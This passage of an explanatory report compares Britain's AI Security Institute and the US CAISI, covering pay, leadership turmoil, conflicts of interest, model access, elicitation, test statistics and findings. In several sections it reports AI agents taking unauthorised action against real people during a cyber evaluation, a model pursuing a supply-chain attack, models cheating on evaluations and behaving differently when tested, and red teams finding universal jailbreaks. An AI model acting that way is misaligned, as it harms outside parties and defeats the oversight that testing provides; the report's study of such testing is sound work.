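| 4 | £44,195 | £40,805–£50,805 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £58,040 | £46,960–£56,960 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £71,525 | £53,475–£63,475 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £71,525 | £73,475 | £145,000 |

At the top level, the allowance is larger than the salary. The allowance lets the institute compete for specialists without raising pay for everyone else on the same civil service grade. It also saves the government money on pensions, because the employer contribution is 28.97% of base salary only. For someone whose total pay is £145,000, the government contributes about £20,700 a year, half of what it would contribute if the whole amount were salary. Few recruits start near the top. For the advertised post, researching whether models hide their abilities or reasoning, the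 institute expected to hire at level 4, or possibly level 5 for an exceptional candidate.

Developers pay far more than the institute does. The New York Times reported that many of the institute's employees had turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages, and that some called their work a government "tour of duty". The phrase suggests that they see the work as public service for a limited time, and that many will probably leave. To attract them, the institute offers access to models before release, freedom from commercial pressure, direct influence on policy and opportunities to publish, which few other employers can match.

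Selection and security vetting also make hiring harder. Technical candidates may face up to six stages, including a technical assessment and an interview with senior leaders. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Security vetting is a bigger obstacle. The middle levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. An American who moves to London to test models could therefore start work quickly but might wait years for access to the intelligence that makes government testing distinctive.

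The institute's budget is £66 million a year. Even if it paid 100 technical staff at the top rate, their salaries and pensions would cost only about £17 million, a quarter of the total. The rest can pay for other employees, computing, outside contractors and research grants. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in Hürriyet Daily News. That equals nearly two years of the institute's current budget, but how much the institute can grow depends on how long the money has to last.

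The institute's leadership changed considerably in 2026. Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, was interim director in May. For personal reasons, Leung gave up her full-time jobs as chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute now lists Gal and Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, among its past leaders. By late November it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Losing several founders in a short time could hurt an institute that recruits partly on their reputations, but the government has filled the top post.

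### The American institute inside a standards agency

The US Commerce Department created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions, within NIST, the standards agency that had published large tests of facial recognition. NIST was a sensible host because it had long experience of measuring technology and writing voluntary standards with companies. It also could not punish companies, so they had less to fear from sharing information with it.

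That choice also separated testing from the power to act on the results. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, contrasts this with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards that manufacturers have to meet. NIST could test AI and publish the results, but it relied on companies to cooperate with any standards it set.

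The institute was short of money from the start. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in March 2024 and appropriated the same amount for 2026. Biden's executive order had also begun a drive to recruit AI specialists into government through faster hiring procedures, and by July 2024 the White House counted more than 200 recruits. But they were spread across many agencies, which mostly wanted help using AI in their own work.

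American federal employees usually serve a probationary period of a year or two, when managers can dismiss them more easily. In February 2025, a month after Trump returned to office, news organisations reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. The institute had done most of its hiring in the previous year, so the plan threatened it more than older parts of NIST. The institute survived, but potential recruits had learned that a government job might not be secure.

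In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). He said the centre would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation while keeping AI systems secure. A body that both promotes and tests American AI companies has a reason to go easy on them, since a bad test result may look like a failure to promote the industry. Britain has a milder version of this problem, because UK AISI was built within a department that also wanted the country's AI industry to expand.

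### The events of 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A Commerce official told Mitchell that the department had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still completing his onboarding. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, however, cites a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributes his departure after four days to his Anthropic ties.

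Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, had declared the company a supply chain risk. If the administration removed Burns because of this dispute, it held his association with Anthropic against him at a time when it needed someone who understood the company's models.

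In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause public reports on the models it reviewed while the government carried out Trump's new executive order on early access to models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributed this to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. CAISI would continue to test models and share results with other agencies. Some officials reportedly complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

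Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only on 30 June, also took over as acting director of CAISI.

He still held both jobs in November, when the Associated Press reported that the centre had published nothing since the halt and that Congress had been asking why since August. By then the administration had given CAISI its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two anonymous former officials also said that the government had recently asked the centre's officials, who still formally belonged to the Commerce Department, to report informally to a White House office.

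### Why a government wants its own experts

The main argument for funding such teams is that they help prevent regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Capture can happen without bribery, because a regulator with too little expertise depends on companies for its facts, and companies naturally present the facts that favour them.

In the running example, suppose officials want the developer to test its model with specialist biology tools connected before it releases the weights in May. The developer replies that this would take four months. A biologist who has done similar work might know it takes a week, but an official without that knowledge has to accept the estimate or risk imposing an absurd rule. The company may not be lying, since its engineers may have assumed the most difficult method. After enough decisions like this, the rules will suit the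 developers even if everyone is honest.

The Frontier AI Taskforce also argued in 2023 that a "neutral third party" had to develop the tests, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". UK AISI and CAISI are not regulators, but ministers and lawmakers who write rules can use their findings to check what developers tell them.

Expertise reduces this dependence but does not end it, because the companies still control much of the evidence. The New York Times reported that British researchers receive no information about how developers train leading models, but UK AISI says it has privileged access to companies' "development approaches". Either way, the companies decide what to share, because the institute has no regulatory power. Its staff may be able to spot a misleading claim but hesitate to point it out in public if they think the company might become less helpful.

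### When the experts come from the industry

Governments usually get expertise by hiring people from developers, which raises doubts about whether those staff are independent. In 2023 most people who understood frontier models had worked for the companies that built them or had been paid to test them. Even the cybersecurity specialist who led Trail of Bits' work with the taskforce had led a safety evaluation at OpenAI.

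Staff hired from AI developers can bring the industry's interests with them. Some own shares in a developer and would lose money if the government restricted it. Others may hope to return to a developer and be reluctant to make enemies there. The hardest influence to detect is a shared outlook. People who have spent years at frontier companies may assume that someone will build ever more capable models, and see the government's job as making this safer rather than asking whether it should happen. They may also pay more attention to biological weapons than to discrimination by employers, because that is what their former colleagues worried about.

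Some evidence suggests that former insiders are not soft on their old employers. According to The New York Times, UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its red team got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. People who know how safeguards work are often good at breaking them. But developers also benefit from this testing, because they learn about flaws privately and can fix them. The institute's independence would face a harder test if its advice could make a company give up a profitable release, but it has no power to delay one.

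Governments use several safeguards, which work better against some of these problems than others.

Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the taskforce. The company was worth about $4 billion in early 2023 and was heading towards $900 billion by May 2026, so selling cost him a large gain. The sale removed the conflict of interest completely, but a government that demands this of every recruit will lose some of them, especially AI company employees whose shares make up most of their savings.

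An official with a conflict of interest can step aside from particular decisions, which is known as recusal. It works best when the conflict concerns a small part of the job. A tester who used to work for Google can leave Google's models to colleagues, but the head of an institute that tests models from four or five companies cannot stay out of decisions about one of them for long.

**Cooling-off rules** make officials wait before they take a job in the industry they oversaw, or restrict whom they may lobby. The taskforce said that its appointees would be subject to the standard British version, the Business Appointment Rules, when they left. In July 2026, Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office "should explore sanctions" for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* reported that the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a government watchdog, wanted stronger rules and wanted the Cabinet Office to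 look into penalties for people who break them. This suggests that the existing rules depend a good deal on goodwill.

Long waiting periods are a particular problem for teams like UK AISI. A senior civil servant who leaves after 30 years can usually manage a year away from the industry, but a researcher who came for 18 months would find their knowledge of the field out of date after a year's ban. A ban on lobbying former colleagues, with strict rules on confidential information, would burden the researcher much less and prevent some of the same harm.

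Matt Clifford's case shows how difficult this can be. He had been vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board and an AI adviser to the prime minister. In 2026 he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, some of it on AI. The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), told a parliamentary committee that officials learned on 31 July that Clifford planned to join Anthropic. In August they agreed that he could hold both roles if he took no part in decisions that might benefit the company and did not use ARIA's information to help it.

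The new job became public on 2 September, and the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, objected two days later. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she described the job as a global lobbying role and called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest". Clifford resigned from ARIA on 6 September, saying he did not want to distract from its work. McDonald let him stay until 6 November on stricter terms, which barred any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic and required ARIA to report to the department every two weeks on how it was applying them.

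ARIA does not test or regulate AI, so the case is weak evidence about UK AISI itself. But officials had followed the normal procedure and judged the conflict manageable, and their solution lasted less than a week after it became public. Recusal may control what a person decides, but they still know about the government's plans, and the public may not believe recusal is working even when it is.

Burns's removal shows what can happen without a predictable rule. Under a conflict-of-interest rule, candidates know in advance what they must do, such as sell shares or step aside from certain cases, and the same requirements apply to former employees of every company. If press accounts are right, Burns lost his job because of where he had worked, which selling shares could not have changed. A government that disqualifies people for having worked at a developer will avoid one kind of bias but have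 very few qualified candidates left.

### Comparing the two designs

UK AISI and CAISI have similar salary limits but very different budgets, so salary limits don't explain why UK AISI grew and CAISI did not. Britain's top rate is £145,000, or about $195,000, and the main American federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000. CAISI's budget is $10 million, which the Associated Press put at about one-eighth of UK AISI's funding. That would pay for about 45 people at the top British rate plus pension contributions, with nothing left for computing or contractors.

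Britain also hired faster at the start. Its taskforce had a chair whom officials could not easily ignore, its own pay scale and partners who could begin work immediately. The American hiring drive had presidential support too, but the small institute had to compete with larger agencies for attention, and the threat of dismissals later undid some of the benefit. Both teams are still far smaller than the companies they examine.

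#### Closeness to the head of government

Supporters of CAISI's new link to the White House argue that it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The British team grew with similarly close ties to the prime minister, so this is plausible. Senior officials can easily miss the reports of a small technical team deep in a large department. If testers discover in April that a model due for release in May is dangerous, they need to reach someone senior within days.

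Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the centre's decisions, and that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to set policy. An administration fighting a particular developer, as Trump's was with Anthropic, might instead want test results that make the developer's models look worse.

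Accountability depends largely on whether outsiders can see the relationship. Britain published its taskforce's reporting line, and Parliament could question the ministers responsible. An informal arrangement leaves Congress unsure whom to hold responsible if a finding disappears. The danger is greater while CAISI publishes nothing, because nobody outside the government can compare its scientists' findings with the White House's account of them.

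#### Permanence

Political backing can also end when the politician who gave it leaves office. UK AISI, founded by Sunak, a Conservative, has so far kept its funding under two Labour prime ministers, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham. CAISI has been through only one change of president, which brought a new name, a new mandate and a threat to its staff. UK AISI may have survived as much by luck as by design, because it too is part of a government department, and a hostile minister could shrink it.

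A law could make such a body more secure. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, which would have exceeded UK AISI's regular budget. He withdrew the amendment, accepting that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire.

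Such a law would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre, but it would not guarantee funding. Authorising spending does not provide the money, so Congress would still have to pass a separate appropriation each year. A president could also still appoint an incapable director.

Some developers also want a stronger centre. OpenAI called for one shortly before the publication halt, and later urged policymakers to give the centre more money. The company may sincerely want competent testing, and a clean result from a respected federal body would reassure its customers. It may also have a commercial reason. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, have drafted a wider bill that would make CAISI permanent and remove many state AI laws. Developers that dislike California's disclosure rules might think that a good trade.

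#### Freedom to publish

Governments have good reason to keep some test results secret, since attackers can read them too. According to The Wall Street Journal's sources, officials halted CAISI's reports amid growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. UK AISI also shares much of its research only with certain companies and agencies.

A testing body can withhold instructions that attackers could use and still publish its main conclusions. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but did not release it to the public because the model was so good at finding security flaws. UK AISI published findings on it six days later, and security experts cited them widely. Hospitals, banks and other countries' governments can prepare for a threat only if someone tells them about it. Publishing nothing also makes recruitment harder, since scientists build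 their careers on published work.

British researchers can still deliver unwelcome news. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 30 November 2026) reported UK AISI's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham was already asking other governments for an agreement on AI in 2027, so the warning supported his policy. Finding a serious danger in a model that the prime minister wanted to promote would be a harder test of the institute's independence.

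## How a government tests a frontier model

In the March example, a government team with a biologist and some engineers has about eight weeks to find out whether the model could help a beginner work with dangerous pathogens, before the developer releases the weights.

The team has to agree on access with the developer, secure the model, choose a threat to investigate and design tasks. It then has to get the model to perform as well as it can, compare the results with what people manage without it, and report them. Much of this has no settled method. Early in 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), which the British institute AISI published after its first year of testing, is one of the more detailed public accounts.

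### Agreeing access

In June 2023, AI companies promised Britain early or priority access to their models. At Bletchley that November, according to the AI Security Institute, 11 countries and companies including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to work together on safety evaluations. The terms "early" and "priority" specify when testers see a model, but not how deeply they can examine it.

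The companies did better at giving early access to their models than at giving deep access. UK AISI had begun testing models before release by February 2024, and by the end of 2025 it had evaluated more than 30 systems, some before release and some after. But according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), its testers reach developers' models through an API, a connection that sends prompts to a model on someone else's computers. Some of the versions they test have different safeguards from the public ones. The testers often cannot train a model further, which is one reason AISI thinks it may underestimate what models can do.

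Even early access can be brief. In 2025, Anthropic gave UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing group, less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

The American institute made its first testing agreements in 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. That year, it and UK AISI jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect Trump's AI action plan and the commerce secretary's instructions to CAISI. The agreements allow joint research and tests before and after release.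 Meta, which had joined the Bletchley agreement, was not among the five companies. Britain announced its own collaboration with Microsoft the same month.

These American agreements are voluntary, and NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) lists making them among its main tasks. To be useful, an agreement should settle in advance which version the testers will get, how long they will have it, which safeguards will be switched off, and who may publish the results. Otherwise the testers have to negotiate these terms as the release date approaches. The agreement should also cover later changes, because the developer may update the model after the test.

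### How depth and timing affect the result

The most limited form of access is an ordinary customer account. Testers can use it to learn what the safeguards let through, but not what the model could do if someone got past them. Query limits may leave too few attempts for reliable statistics. Testers also cannot start until the model is public.

A developer can improve on this without revealing how its model works by providing a version that has not learned to refuse requests and switching off the separate filters that block dangerous answers. The biologist in the March example could then see whether the model can do what it refused to do. Such access is especially important for a model whose weights will become public, because users can cheaply remove its refusals.

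Deeper access means seeing inside the model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels, which combine access to the model with information about it:

| Level | What testers can do | Information they receive | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
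| Grey-box | Also see some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| White-box | Also examine the model's internal workings in full and train it further | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

They proposed these levels partly because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for outside testers but does not define "appropriate."

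The developer's internal records can save a lot of time. If the developer shares its own test results, the biologist will see that nobody connected the model to specialist tools, and can start there. Information about the training data can show whether it included the test questions.

Developers have some good reasons to limit access. A tester could leak trade secrets, and someone who sees enough next-word probabilities can work out parts of a model's design. Supervising outsiders also takes employees' time. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and rooms where visitors read documents on site. Testers can also use some of the deeper methods through an API, without having a copy of the weights.

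Time limits what testers can do, whatever their level of access. In 2024 UK AISI was piloting three tiers of testing. The first tier is light, automated tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. If these suggest a worrying increase in ability, staff spend another one to two weeks on manual work, such as writing better prompts and devising new attacks. A large jump in ability calls for several weeks of expert red-teaming and perhaps a study with human participants.

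The time Anthropic allowed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was therefore enough to run automated tests, but not to complete even the lightest tier with its usual checks. Even if testers prepare their tasks before a model arrives, they cannot plan how to follow up on a surprising result until they see it.

### Securing the model and the computers

Testers ask models to break into computers, so a poorly isolated test can do real harm. This happened at UK AISI in 2026, when AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation, as the institute disclosed. In October it described changes to its security and published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (an attack through software the target relies on).

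A milder warning had come in April, when an agent in one of the institute's isolated test environments identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators, despite measures to prevent this.

A secure test needs a network that the model cannot leave, accounts with few permissions, a record of everything the model does, and someone who can stop it. But a model that cannot reach the internet may do worse in the test than it would for a real attacker, so testers have to build realistic copies of the websites and tools it would use.

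The test questions need protection too, because a model trained on them may answer correctly without having the skill being tested. UK AISI also withholds the details of its high-risk tasks because they could help people misuse AI.

### Choosing a threat and designing tasks

A team could test a frontier model on thousands of subjects, so it has to choose. UK AISI starts with risk modelling, which means working out step by step how someone might use a model to cause harm and which of its abilities would matter at each step. For the March model, the threat is a beginner whose experiments keep failing. The team therefore needs examples of failed experiments in a beginner's words, rather than university exam questions. UK AISI suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations with such users.

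Even with advice from intelligence agencies, a team may test for the wrong threat or for only part of the right one. UK AISI has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between kinds of cyberattack, so a low score on one doesn't mean the model would score low on the others.

Testers then choose the kind of task. Question sets take the fewest resources. UK AISI has two private sets, on biology and chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. A language model marks the answers using expert-written criteria, and the institute checks its marks against those of human experts. For more realistic tests, the institute asks models to write complete laboratory instructions or search a computer system for a hidden piece of text, known as a flag. In expert red-teaming, a specialist spends time with the model and follows up whatever looks interesting. This examines the model in more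 depth but covers fewer subjects, and the specialist usually tries each scenario only once.

The marking model may reject a correct answer that the experts did not foresee, or accept a confident wrong one. The models being tested also find shortcuts. For instance, an agent that finds the flag in a file the testers left behind by accident gets full marks without breaking into anything. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to read the records of how a model reached its answer, and these can be very long.

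### Eliciting the model's full ability

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. A determined attacker might spend months on this, so a team that records only the model's first answer to a question will usually underestimate the risk. UK AISI tries different prompts and settings, breaks through safeguards, trains the model further where it can, and builds "scaffolding", which is software that gives the model tools and lets it work through a task in many steps.

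In one experiment, the institute's staff spent two weeks improving the scaffolding around a leading model, and the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved scaffolding, the model needed only about 13% as many tokens as before to succeed on a quarter of the tasks.

Testers with a small computing budget may also conclude that a model cannot do something when it has only run out of computing. When UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, it allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated network attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model's performance was still improving at that limit.

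Elicitation can also inflate scores if testers tune their prompts and tools on the same tasks they use to grade the model. UK AISI avoids this by tuning them on one set of tasks and running the final test on another.

### Comparing the model with people and existing tools

Whether a model's score of 60% on biology questions is alarming depends on how well biologists do on them and how well beginners do with a search engine. On UK AISI's biology questions, people with PhDs or similar experience scored 38%. By 2025 the best models scored up to about 61%.

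The right comparison depends on the threat. An expert baseline helps testers judge whether a model could replace a scientist whom a criminal group has failed to recruit. For a lone beginner, testers need to know how much the model adds to what is already on the internet. UK AISI measured this for writing laboratory instructions on recovering a virus, which is easier than carrying them out. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds (uncertainty range 2.8 to 7.9) of writing feasible instructions compared with people who used only the internet.

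#### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on practical work with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety filters that developers normally add.

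The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks of summer 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but that gap could plausibly be chance (p = 0.059). The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a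 plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

A question-and-answer test would have missed most of what held people back. Experts write precise questions for such tests, and the model only has to answer them. In the laboratory, beginners had to know what to ask and notice when the answer was wrong. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching someone.

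The trial could have missed a real benefit to beginners. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models are also more than a year old, and the researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The researchers consulted their funders about the design but did not give them authority over it.

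UK AISI says its unpublished laboratory studies show that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have access to a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier use and success at growing cells. Until the institute publishes its study designs, outsiders cannot tell whether the difference comes from the models, the tasks or the participants.

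Few governments could run such a trial before every release. The sessions alone would fill the time between March and May, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session. Testers can instead run an occasional trial to find out which automated scores correlate with how much a model actually helps beginners, then track those scores in new models. CAISSI is taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for such studies.

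### What 50 failures in a row prove

Suppose the team connects the March model to specialist tools and asks it 50 times to find the mistake in a failed experiment. Even if it fails every time, it might succeed on a later attempt.

Let p be the model's true rate of success on this task. If the attempts are independent, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

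(1 − p)^50 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

A model could succeed almost 6% of the time and still have a one-in-twenty chance of failing all 50 attempts. For any run of failures, this success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, which here gives 6%.

A success rate of 6% can be dangerous. Someone who tried 100 times at that rate would have a better than 99% chance of getting at least one right answer, though a beginner might not recognise it. The team would need 299 failures in a row to bring the upper limit on the true rate below 1%. UK AISI usually repeats each task ten times, and ten failures on one task are compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. The institute gets more precise averages by combining many tasks.

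Small samples also make success rates uncertain. In UK AISI's April tests, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Those two figures alone are weak evidence of improvement. Better evidence is that the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

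The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but they may not be. If the team makes ten attempts at each of five experiments, and the model lacks a fact it needs for one experiment, it will fail all ten attempts at that experiment. The 50 attempts then provide little more information than five would. UK AISI allows for this by treating each task, rather than each attempt, as one observation when it calculates margins of error.

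The 6% limit also applies only to the tasks, prompts and tools that the team used. NIST's statistical guidance, as ExecutiveGov describes it, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general, and recommends different calculations for each. Testers can't use either calculation to estimate how a model would perform with a tool they never connected.

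### Reporting to the developer and ministers

The developer needs details, such as the exact prompts that got past its safeguards, so that it can fix the problem before release. Ministers need to know what the model can do, how sure the testers are and what the testers could not examine. If the team had too little access to reach a conclusion, it should say so in its summary instead of reporting "no dangerous abilities found".

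Until late 2025, UK AISI mainly shared its results inside government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The trends report made many of them public without naming the models, so customers cannot tell which products have weak safeguards.

Politics can affect how a government presents its results. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This is a useful warning to customers, but in NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the findings as proof that "American AI dominates".

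### What UK AISI has found

UK AISI has found rapid improvement in every field it has tested. In late 2023, the best models succeeded less than 9% of the time on apprentice-level cyber tasks. By late 2025, they succeeded half the time, and one model had completed tasks that usually require a person with more than ten years of experience. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of these expert tasks in April 2026. On software tasks that take a person at least an hour, the success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025.

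In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

Some safeguards have improved too. UK AISI tested two models released six months apart for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. Finding one took an expert ten minutes for the older model and more than seven hours for the newer one. But the gains were mostly in biology and at certain companies, and the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

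UK AISI's cyber simulations are easier than real attacks in important ways. The simulated network that Mythos Preview took over had no staff defending it, and setting off alarms did not count against the model. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access to them, but was not sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

### A CAISI assessment from start to finish

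CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 shows how these steps fit together. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released the model's weights on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published its findings on 17 July. The findings came out after the reported halt to CAISI's public reports, so the halt cannot have covered every model.

CAISI did not need an agreement with Z.ai, since anyone could download the model. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which kept the tests away from the developer's systems. To check that it had set the model up correctly, it first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. Then it compared the model with American ones, as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) sets out. Some of the scores, in percent, were:

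| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in browser software | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| Finding hidden flags | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It judged the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

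CAISI's private program-rewriting test was especially informative because developers could not have trained on it. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on this test the model did significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6. Small details of method also affected scores, which were 5–10% lower on the mathematics tests without a particular prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

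CAISI switched off the safeguards around the American models to measure their ability, and used the public versions to measure the safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks and stated no malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI got these results from the model as Z.ai released it, with its refusals in place.

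### Can testers keep up?

Testers have more trouble judging a model when its answers go beyond their own knowledge. In cyber tests this is manageable, because a computer can check whether the model found the hidden flag. In biology, someone has to decide whether a new set of laboratory instructions would work, and experts may disagree or be wrong. UK AISI has tried some of the models' instructions in a real laboratory, but that is slow.

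Tests also become less useful as models improve. The four models in CAISI's comparison all scored above 97% on school mathematics, so that test can no longer distinguish between strong models. UK AISI expects its undefended computer networks to become too easy as well, and plans to build networks with active defences. Its original test suites took thousands of hours to develop, according to *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*. Each new model can also work on longer tasks, so thorough testing takes more time and computing, while developers are releasing models quickly.

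A model may also behave differently during a test, performing worse than it could or behaving better than it would for a real user. UK AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its tests for signs that models had deliberately underperformed. It found none, although a few models detected that they were being tested and acted differently. The search looked mainly at what the models wrote, so it could have missed deliberate underperformance that the text didn't reveal. Testers can compare results across realistic and artificial settings or look for signs inside the model, but looking inside requires deeper access than developers usually give.

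For all these reasons, UK AISI considers the science "too nascent" to certify that a model is safe. Government testing can give false comfort, particularly when ministers want good news, but critics who conclude that it mostly does so overlook how differently a model's successes and failures count as evidence. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that when a model completes a task, testers know it has at least that much ability, even without perfect access or a complete list of threats. Similarly, UK AISI needed only one working universal jailbreak per system to establish that the safeguards could be bypassed.

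Positive results still need checking, because the model may have cheated or the test may be much easier than the real task. In the March example, suppose the model corrects a failed experiment in April and the biologist confirms in the laboratory that the correction works. Officials then know the model has this ability before anyone has downloaded the weights, even if they don't know how often it would succeed or what else it can do.

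## Legal power to act on what testing finds

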